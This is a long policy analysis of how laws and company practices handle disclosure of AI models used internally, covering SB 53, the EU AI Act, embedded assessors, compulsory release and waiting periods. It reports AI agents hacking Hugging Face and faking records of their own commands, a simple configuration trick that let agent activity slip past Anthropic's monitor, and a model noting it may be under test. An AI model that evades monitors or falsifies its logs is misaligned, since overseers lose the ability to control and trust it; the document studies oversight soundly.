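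An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the redactions are so heavy that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders and trustees decide whether both conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. The reviewer gets the report with almost nothing removed, has 30 days to comment, and publishes its findings, including any complaints about the redactions.

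METR's review of the February report shows what such a check can achieve. Anthropic planned changes in response to METR's criticism of its evidence on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took those changes into account and contained no remaining complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence, though it still recommended staff surveys with larger samples and more detailed answer options. METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on the original, so anyone can see that the first version fell short. If the exchange had been private, between a company and an agency, the public would have seen at most the corrected version.

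#### Would the report come in time?

Under Anthropic's policy, the information in a Risk Report may be up to 30 days old at publication. The Next Web reports that the August report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, which is the full 30 days. The next report can follow up to six months later, when the information in the August report would be seven months old.

Suppose the company in the example published a Risk Report in month 0, so the next is due by month 6. If the company recognised the risk in month 1, the 30-day rule for significantly riskier internal models could bring publication forward to month 2. But if it decides the extra risk isn't significant, it can leave the model out of the month 6 report, and the public may first hear of the model at release.

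The company therefore has a lot of control over the timing, except for models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research, which the next report must always include. Delaney and colleagues would instead require a risk report whenever a developer deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and the report would have to argue that the deployment was safe. In the example, the company would have to write this report in month 1. It could still argue about what "substantially" means, but it couldn't wait for the next scheduled report.

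Risk Reports are also voluntary unless a law requires something similar, as some laws now do. Most people won't read 186 pages, so they will learn what the reports contain from journalists and bloggers, who will concentrate on whatever is new or embarrassing. That may be good, since many people heard about the missing filters within days.

### Where the approaches help each other

The primer's disclosures would complement a public system card. A company that had written a private card in month 1 would already have done much of the work for the public one it needed in month 7.

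The public card could also help the agency judge the private one. If outsiders found a dangerous ability within a week of release that the company's team had missed in month 1, the agency would have reason to doubt the team's tests of other internal models, including those that outsiders will never be able to test. The agency could also compare the two cards, and the company would need to explain any dangerous result that appeared only in the private one.

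Anthropic's proposal could also give the primer's first recommendation some legal force, because it would prohibit companies from lying about whether they had followed their safety frameworks. A company that promised to test every internal model and falsely claimed to have done so would break the law, even if it never released those models. But companies could still promise little about internal models, so the two proposals would do more together than separately.

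### Where they conflict

While a model is still internal, Stix and colleagues would keep its capabilities confidential, whereas Ball and Kokotajlo would announce them so that the public can debate what to do. A company can't do both with the same test result in month 1. Publishing only its safeguards at that point might satisfy METR but probably not Ball and Kokotajlo.

Release-focused rules may also discourage release. If a company has to publish a model's worst test results only when it releases the model, it can avoid embarrassment by keeping the model for internal use. This effect is probably small for a profitable product, because writing a system card costs little compared with the income. It would be larger for a model that was useful in research, unimpressive as a product and bad at following rules. Outsiders have good reason to want to know about such a model, but under release-focused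 rules they wouldn't hear about it.

Starting the duty at internal use would remove this incentive but create a smaller one to keep calling a model experimental as more people use it. Confidentiality also needs an end date, or what a company tells an agency in month 1 could stay secret permanently. Under a reasonable compromise, the company would give the agency the system card before staff get access, then publish it with redactions at release or a year after staff began using the model, whichever came first. In the example, the public would get the card in month 7 if the company released the model and in month 13 if it didn't. That is late, but a company could no longer avoid publication by never releasing the model.

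## Which laws now require disclosure about internal use?

By December 2026, a California law clearly required the largest AI companies to tell the state about the risks of using their own models internally. A European law may require something similar, depending on how one interprets a few of its definitions.

Stix and colleagues had also begun with definitions, asking in their review of American and European legal texts whether "deploy" could cover a company's use of its own system.

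### What does "deploy" mean?

The clearest wording was in bills such as the VET AI Act, a US Senate proposal that defined a deployer as an entity that operates an AI system "for internal use or for use by a third party". The Colorado AI Act, which was already law, and other texts defined "deploy" simply as "use". A Texas bill defined it as "put into effect or commercialize", and Stix and colleagues took the "or" as a sign that selling a system is only one way of deploying it.

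Apollo Research said it was only assessing what the legal language could support in theory. It did not recommend these readings or advocate "extensive or creative interpretation". It concluded that lawmakers who wanted to cover internal use already had legal language they could use.

The texts are weak precedents, though. The three federal bills that mentioned a company's own use of AI had lapsed with the previous Congress in January 2025, before the primer came out. Many of the state texts concern automated decisions about people, such as hiring. The primer's example is a Washington State bill against algorithmic discrimination, which might have applied to an AI company that used a system to assign tasks to its research engineers. The bill would have required the company to make sure the system treated the engineers fairly, but it would not have stopped the company from letting the same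 system rewrite the code that monitors the system.

A Vermont bill came closer to what Apollo wanted. It would have required a deployer to submit a risk assessment before using a system in the state and every two years afterwards, plus test results after one, six and twelve months.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a company's own use?

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them "into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Stix and colleagues thought this could reasonably describe internal deployment.

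However, Article 2(6) of the Act exempts scientific research, and the primer deals with that exemption badly. Its appendix discusses the exemption only as it appears in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. The appendix correctly argues that a recital can't override a binding article, but Article 2(6) is itself binding.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a later paper by one of the primer's co-authors, corrects this. It treats whether the Act covers internal deployment as an open question and gives four arguments that it does. Suppose the company with the coding agent has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Dublin.

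- If the company gives the Dublin staff access, it is arguably putting a system into service for its own use in the Union.
- It is arguably also placing the system on the market, because the Act's definition covers free supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and other EU rules interpret that phrase broadly enough to include use in the company's own business.
- The Dublin office uses the agent, and the Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their authority.
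- If only the San Francisco staff run the agent but send its research results to Dublin, the Act may still apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the Union.

The second argument is the weakest, and Pistillo admits it strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market". The first and third are fairly straightforward. All four depend on some link to Europe, so a company could probably avoid them by keeping both the agent and its results out of its European offices.

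#### Models and systems

The EU AI Act's duties on "systemic risk", which includes loss of control, apply to general-purpose models, not to the systems built from them. The Act covers such a model only once a company places it on the market, and its definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then.

Pistillo replies that frontier companies rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to code, tools and computing power, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

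This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote. The duties on models don't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company's lawyers would surely cite this exception first, but a regulator could answer that an agent writing the training code for the next commercial model is essential to that product. That answer works well for automated AI research, the use that worries Apollo most, and less well for a model that the company never connects to anything it sells.

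#### The research exemption

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might argue that this exemption covers all of its research department's work.

In the summary of its memorandum *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research argues for a much narrower reading of the research exemption. Under this reading, science has to be the only purpose of both a model's training and its use. The Act does cover "product-oriented" research, which it mentions separately. Apollo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research must take place in controlled conditions and at laboratory scale, and must not aim to develop a product. A simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies would qualify, as would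 a model that researchers had deliberately made deceptive to study deception.

On this reading, a company that uses AI to build its next commercial model gets no exemption. Anthropic's Model 2 would probably not be exempt either, at least if European staff used it, because the company was using it heavily for coding. But Apollo Research concedes that the European Commission might treat very large AI projects as science, as it would a particle accelerator. The narrow reading fits the words "sole purpose" better, but it was untested when Kwon and Casper reviewed the Act in January 2026.

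#### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it will meet the AI Act's requirements for these models. For the riskiest models, signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale. They may continue developing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

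When a signatory places a model on the market, it must write a detailed Model Report. According to Pistillo, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company will use AI to develop the model further over the next six months. A European regulator should therefore learn much about the model's past internal use that system cards usually leave out, though only at release.

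Kwon and Casper find that, for a model that never goes on sale, the regulator mainly gets the company's general safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures, and reports of any serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary and applies only to models that the AI Act already covers. If a company successfully argues that the Act doesn't cover a model because it is used for "purely internal processes", the Code's commitments about the model's whole lifecycle don't apply to it either.

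### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, but adds separate duties for models that a company uses itself. It therefore covers internal use without needing the broad reading of "deploy" that the primer explored. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

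There is no evidence that the primer led to SB 53, which was already a bill when the primer came out. Stix and colleagues cite the bill in a footnote on whistleblowers. In the law's opening findings, the legislature credits a state working group on frontier AI.

The main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

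#### The public framework

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the company does the following:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally";
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
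- protects the weights of unreleased models against both outsiders and its own staff;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the oversight clause to growing concern about AI systems that evade their controls.

This requirement turns much of the primer's first recommendation into law, but the company still chooses its own thresholds and tests. It could comply by honestly describing a weak procedure. If it promises a strong procedure and doesn't follow it, the state can fine the company, which no government could do when such promises were purely voluntary.

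#### The confidential summaries

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and give the office in writing.

Suppose the company with the coding agent reports at the end of each quarter. Its 40 engineers get access in mid-February, and the office receives a summary about six weeks later, at the end of March. The public report comes in June, when the company releases the agent. If the company had told the office it would report every six months, the summary and the public report could arrive in the same month. For much of 2026, Anthropic had a two-month gap between internal use and release. With a gap that short, even a quarterly summary could arrive after the model was on sale.

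The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them. A legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish risk assessments of internal models. The legislature replaced that duty with the confidential summaries, which are close to Apollo's targeted transparency.

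The law also makes the summaries hard to pass on. It expressly allows the office to forward incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't list the internal-use summaries. The annual public report that the office must produce from January 2027 covers incidents but not the summaries, so one small office may be the only body that ever reads them.

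The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the law's reporting duties may become a formality, with companies submitting documents that meet the requirement but inform nobody. That seems a real danger because few people will read these documents and nobody outside can check them. It is illegal to make false statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage outright lies, but companies could still submit truthful summaries that are useless.

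#### Incidents

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must specify whether the incident involved internal use.

California's definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts even without injury, but only if the model was trying to subvert its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition would not cover a harmless change that the coding agent merged without the promised human review, though the primer's broader one would.

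The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a harder case. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents had reportedly tried to cover their tracks during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But someone, starting with the company, would still have to judge whether their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In September 2026, Newsom used the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to ask officials to consider a definition that covered recent incidents of this kind, presumably because he doubted that the existing one did.

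#### Employees and fines

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers or violations, and to update the person who made a report every month. They must also share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, though a report that accuses one of them need not be shared with that person. Stix and colleagues wanted an independent third party to run the channel, but SB 53 allows the company to run it.

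SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments to the bill removed contractors. An engineer who uses the model every day and notices something odd may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. A leading company would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a public lawsuit than about the money.

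### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Kwon and Casper find its provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's, including the framework and the quarterly confidential summaries. Companies have only 72 hours to report a critical incident, and large developers must register with the state and renew every two years. The act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower rules. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a model developed and used only in San Francisco could fall outside it.

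Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

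The Illinois audits could cover internal use even without wording that specifically addresses it. A large developer's California framework has to cover internal models. If the company uses the same framework in Illinois, an auditor checking whether the company follows it will have to look at how the company treats those models. A company could try to avoid this by writing a separate, narrower framework for Illinois, but it would then have to explain publicly why its promises differed.

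The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress on the day Newsom signed SB 53, would require deeper disclosure than any of the state laws. Kwon and Casper report that it would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, and that its evaluations would cover scheming and loss of control. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, and the penalty for not complying is a ban on deployment. A company that never releases its model would arguably have to hand over the weights on request, but a ban on releasing the model would not affect it.

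### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and the federal bill, and found three recurring problems. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. The rules are designed for companies assessing a finished product, while internal systems keep changing. And regulators don't know which internal systems exist, so they can't ask about them. The table adapts their comparison and adds California's option of a different schedule.

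| | Does internal use count? | When does the regulator hear of changes? | What stays out of sight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, except for purely scientific research | When the company judges a change to be material | Detailed results for models that never go on sale |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Test data behind the summaries |
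| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined word and a link to New York | Every three months | Test data, and which models a registered company has |
| Federal bill | Perhaps, but the penalty applies only to release | Through yearly updates to Congress | Companies the government doesn't know to ask |

#### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper treat the undefined word "extensively" as the most notable gap in the two state laws. A company could indeed argue that use by 40 engineers is not "extensive". But in the California statute, the word appears only in the clause about the decision to use a model. The clause on managing risks from internal use and the duty to send summaries both cover "internal use" of any extent, so a company that exploited the vague word would avoid fewer obligations than their analysis implies.

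The revenue threshold may be a bigger gap. A company that trained a powerful model but sold nothing could have almost no revenue, and would then not have to give the state a framework or any summaries. Safe Superintelligence, which plans no product until it has built a superintelligence, could be in this position if it trains a large enough model. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the law would require the least from the kind of company that best fits the primer's prediction of AI that its developer never releases.

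The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that will also need attention as algorithms improve. Reason argues that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations with one that took half as many 16 months later, and the law wouldn't cover the newer model. Leading companies keep using more computing power, so their best internal models will probably stay above the threshold, but a small, efficient research model might not. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to these definitions every year.

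#### Systems that keep changing

In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change looked important enough to disclose. They suggest that quarterly reports may describe a system only at single moments while it keeps changing.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is more positive, and describes the combination of quarterly summaries, annual updates and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". That is fair if the alternative is a single check before release. Four summaries a year can show a trend, and a careful official would notice if the March summary described far more autonomy than the December one. Whether quarterly reporting is frequent enough depends on the pace of the research, which had roughly doubled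 at Anthropic by autumn 2026.

A better rule would combine the two approaches by requiring the company to report every quarter and whenever it gave a system a new kind of permission, such as access to training code. A new permission is easier to recognise than a "material" change in capability, because somebody has to grant it. The EU Code already names access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a Model Report.

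#### What regulators can't see

According to Kwon and Casper, regulators need information about a system to establish that the law covers it, but can't demand that information until they have done so. They say New York's register helps because it at least shows which companies to ask.

For now, it is easy to identify the companies that train frontier models, because very few can afford to and most of them are famous. It is much harder to learn that one of them has an undisclosed model. Neither registration nor a general framework reveals that, and the summaries will do so only if the company discusses its models individually. The public learned of Anthropic's Model 2 because the company chose to disclose it. A list of internal models above the computing threshold, with the date staff first used each one, would take a company little effort to produce and would give regulators specific models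 to ask about.

### How California is carrying out its law

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They defend this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, since acting too early could lock in bad policies, though waiting too long could be dangerous.

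The recommendations leave several basic decisions to the state at the start of implementation, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also include building California's capacity for evaluation, ensuring that it gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

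For internal use, the state so far relies on a company's summary of its own assessment, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check it. People who could do the checking are also scarce. One of the guide's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, one on certifying independent organisations to assess AI systems and one on registering AI auditors. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the assessors. His executive order also asked for advice on requiring independent verification of companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and on placing verifiers inside the laboratories.

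The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of the companies, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would have to be more open about automated AI research.

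The legislature would have to pass these proposals into law. If it did, California would go well beyond the primer, which left the decision about internal use to a board that the company appoints. A cap on automated research would let the state restrict what a company does with its own model, even if nobody else ever used it.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". But AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI has a good case for released models, since customers, researchers and journalists can act on what they read. Its case is weaker for internal models, where the most specific information goes to one office that may not publish it. For disclosure to change how companies behave internally, that office will need the power and staff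 to respond.

### How much of the primer is now law?

The table compares the primer's main elements with SB 53, the most explicit of the laws in force.

| The primer's element | Closest duty in SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework that covers internal models | A public framework that covers internal use, which the company must follow | Law, though the company sets its own thresholds |
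| Scheming tests before internal use | A description of how the company manages models that get around oversight | Weaker, with no required test |
| Outside specialists | A description of how the company uses third parties | Weaker |
| Internal usage policy | None | Missing |
| Outside oversight board | A description of "internal governance practices" | Missing |
| System card for staff before they get access | None | Missing |
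| Test results and safety case for an agency | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Weaker |
| Incident reporting | Reports within 15 days, for a narrow set of incidents | Law, but narrower |
| Disaster plan agreed with government | A description of how the company responds to incidents | Weaker, with no joint plan |
| Whistleblower channel | An anonymous channel, and a ban on retaliation against risk staff | Law, but narrower |

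California already exceeds Stix and colleagues' recommendations in two ways. Its rules are compulsory, and the public can read companies' frameworks, which must describe their approach to internal use in more detail than the public outline proposed in the primer.

California's law does not require a usage policy or an outside board, and these omissions matter most for the risk of concentrated power. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves a similar gap. The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. In the primer's coup scenario, the model follows the instructions of an executive who supervises it closely, so the definition would not cover the coup unless it involved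 such a weapon. The company could assess every risk the law covers and report honestly each quarter without having to disclose who was using the model.

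## Would resident assessors, compulsory release or waiting periods do more?

Both California's law and the primer rely mostly on what companies report about themselves. In the autumn of 2026, several people proposed other ways to deal with internal use. Companies could have independent assessors work in their offices, release a model before using it to build the next one, or delay using it for that purpose.

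### Assessors inside the building

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that self-reporting is weak in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The company's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Brittney Ball (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. He proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did.

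Nine days later GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published a detailed plan for such arrangements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out and answers seven questions that a company and its assessors would have to settle.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can reach, model alignment | All of these, at a minimum |
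| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the access that comparable employees have |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they look? | When the company asks, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them in advance, and make the company give reasons for any refusal |
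| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if the board fails to act |

The best argument for having assessors work on the premises comes from a trial in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic used to monitor its internal agents. Changing one setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a different tool, so the monitoring skipped it. The system also missed everything done by subagents, the helpers an agent starts. Simple tricks fooled the monitors even when METR had given them a warning about the attack. METR thought the problem with the setting would have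 been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester with only remote access to the model would probably have missed it.

A company's own figures can also be accurate but misleading. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic. But the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. The figure would have reassured an official who read it in one of the primer's files, but an assessor inside OpenAI could have asked which kinds of work it left out.

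Assessors could also study a model while it is still in training. During one training run for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop writing such remarks without changing how it behaves, so the finished version can look better than a half-trained one did. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to test versions saved during training. The primer's outside specialists would mainly see a system once it was ready for staff to use.

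#### Who would find out, and how could a company avoid it?

The public would learn much more under this plan than under the primer's recommendations, although a model in use from January might not appear in a report until the end of March. The reports would mostly describe safeguards rather than capabilities, so they are unlikely to set off a race.

A company can limit what assessors find. Staff who know that an outsider can read a messaging channel may move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Access can also be narrower than it sounds. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity. About 7% of the transcripts they reviewed showed signs that agents had faked the record of their own commands.

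Charnock and colleagues would let a company redact sensitive information but leave editorial control with the assessors, who would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. That rule would have been useful in METR's heavily redacted autumn study of Anthropic. But they also mention an exit clause, which would reassure nervous companies by letting them withdraw before the findings come out. Companies shouldn't get this clause, because it would defeat the purpose of the plan by letting a company host assessors for months, dislike the draft, and publish nothing.

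American law requires a federal inspector to be present while a meat plant slaughters animals, so the work has to stop if the inspector leaves. The nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant. As of December 2026, the AI companies' arrangements were voluntary, so a company could send its assessors home and carry on working. Amodei wanted a law to require such arrangements. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also promised assessors employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed only general support.

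#### What it costs

The work at OpenAI grew from two planned days on site to six, and the AI tools used to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000. Few organisations can do this work, and assessors who spend the year at one company cannot test models at another during that time. They also learn commercial secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an assessor may join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. Under such a rule, an assessor might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an ordinary engineer, who may be free to move the next day.

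Legal risk may deter companies from inviting assessors in more than expense does. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on what had gone wrong. A company that invites assessors in creates similar documents about itself, and so takes on a legal risk that its rivals can avoid by refusing. That is a good reason to make the arrangement compulsory for everyone.

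#### What would the assessors check?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control, so even an assessor with excellent access might have only a personal judgment to report.

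The primer's safety cases and usage policies would give embedded assessors definite claims to check. An assessor can check claims such as "a person reviews every change this agent makes" or "12 people can use the model without filters" in an afternoon, and readers would then have a reason to believe the documents. So embedded assessments add to the primer's recommendations, especially those on oversight and transparency.

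But the minimum scope that Charnock and colleagues propose covers AI agents, not the company's leaders, so an assessor could follow it fully without asking what the chief executive uses the best model for.

### Release it before you use it

On 24 November Jacob Brinton proposed letting companies use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. Brinton argued that a gap between internal and public models hides progress and makes the race worse, and that companies could tolerate the rule because they would keep their revenue. Brinton didn't think the rule would slow AI enough by itself.

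Dwarkesh Patel's stricter version, published on 2 December, would require a company to make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry, and thinks it would give everyone more practice at aligning models, alert governments, and stop the leading company from building up power unseen.

Compulsory release would reduce secrecy more than any measure in the primer. Anthropic could not have used its unreleased Model 2 to develop later models without putting it on sale. Companies would also have less reason to keep an awkward model internal, because an unreleased model could no longer speed up their research.

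Stix and colleagues wanted to tell the public little because news of a big lead might make rivals cut corners. Patel expects the opposite effect from a public 90-day wait, because competitors could see how far ahead the company is and know that it isn't yet using the new model to pull further away. That seems plausible for companies that are close together. But a company that is far behind could test the model for itself, and seeing what is possible could still give it a reason to hurry.

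#### Models that are dangerous to release

Some of the people who build the models think companies should keep them in-house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who describe a growing gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Compulsory release could let anyone who got past a model's filters use it for help with bioweapons.

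Patel answers that companies could take as long as they needed to build filters and monitors, and would not have to release every model. But if a company doesn't trust those protections enough to release a model to the public, Patel argues, it shouldn't let the model build its successor, which Patel considers far more dangerous. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) similarly argues that companies should take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

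Patel says that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of the ones it must solve before using the model to build its successor. This is convincing about monitoring, because a monitor that can't detect a stranger asking for help with a pathogen is unlikely to detect a group of agents secretly poisoning training data. It is less convincing about the models themselves. A company whose only users are 40 known employees doesn't have to prevent millions of strangers from misusing an obedient model, so a model can fail a test for public release for reasons that have little to do with loss of control.

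People outside the company may also learn less from the 90 days than Patel hopes. To keep foreign competitors from using American models to speed up their own research, Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research. That is a sensible precaution, but it would prevent outsiders from seeing how the model behaves when it does the work that the rule is about. Patel's example pairs an internal model, Mythos, with a public one, Fable. Customers would find out whether Fable lies to them about their spreadsheets, but not whether Mythos sabotages a training run.

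The rule would also give a company a strong reason to decide that a model's safeguards were good enough before they were. When Anthropic paused general release in November because its misuse filters weren't good enough, its research could presumably continue with whatever models it had. Under Patel's rule, every week of that pause would also have held up research with the new model. An independent body would have to judge whether a model was ready for release, or the rule might lead to the releases that Anthropic's staff fear.

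#### Loopholes and costs

A company could try to satisfy the rule by releasing a version that costs $1,000 a question or lacks most of the model's useful abilities. It could keep training the same model and say it had no successor. Or it could argue that its staff were using the model only to improve customer products, even though the same code also ran in its training system. A law would have to specify how similar the public and internal versions must be, and someone would have to compare them, which outsiders can't do without access to both.

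An honest company would mainly lose time. If preparing a model for release takes two months, roughly the recent gap at Anthropic, the company can't use the model to develop its successor until about five months after training ends. It would also have to do the release work that Patel expects companies to neglect as research becomes more valuable than sales.

Compulsory release would replace part of the primer's transparency recommendation, since people can learn more from using a model than from reading a confidential file. It would not replace tests before internal use, because an engineer could still give the model access to the company's customer software on the day it finished training.

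### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a wait without compulsory release. The essay outlines five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

The new part of Amodei's proposal is the speed limit. He suggests that a model with significantly greater capabilities should not work on making future models more capable for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The limit is meant to distinguish routine work, such as writing code for filtering data, from a model building its successor with no human involvement, and that successor building another. AI companies have used AI for the routine work for years, and Amodei doesn't want to ban it.

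Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Safety and security work is exempt, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, according to Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

#### How much time would a wait buy?

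A company doesn't stop work during the wait, because it still has its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast. With a wait of *W* days, the time lost on that generation is

W × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

For a 60-day wait, that is about five and a half days. If the new model doubled the pace again, the loss would be 30 days. The speeds are invented, but the formula shows why a waiting period might suit Amodei's purpose. It delays a company only slightly while each model is a small improvement on the last, and delays it more if progress starts to accelerate sharply.

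The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has made more serious estimates. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if companies kept it up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are middle values from wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model in many small steps might hardly have to wait at all.

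Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked further ahead, to superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation. Even the longer delay is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

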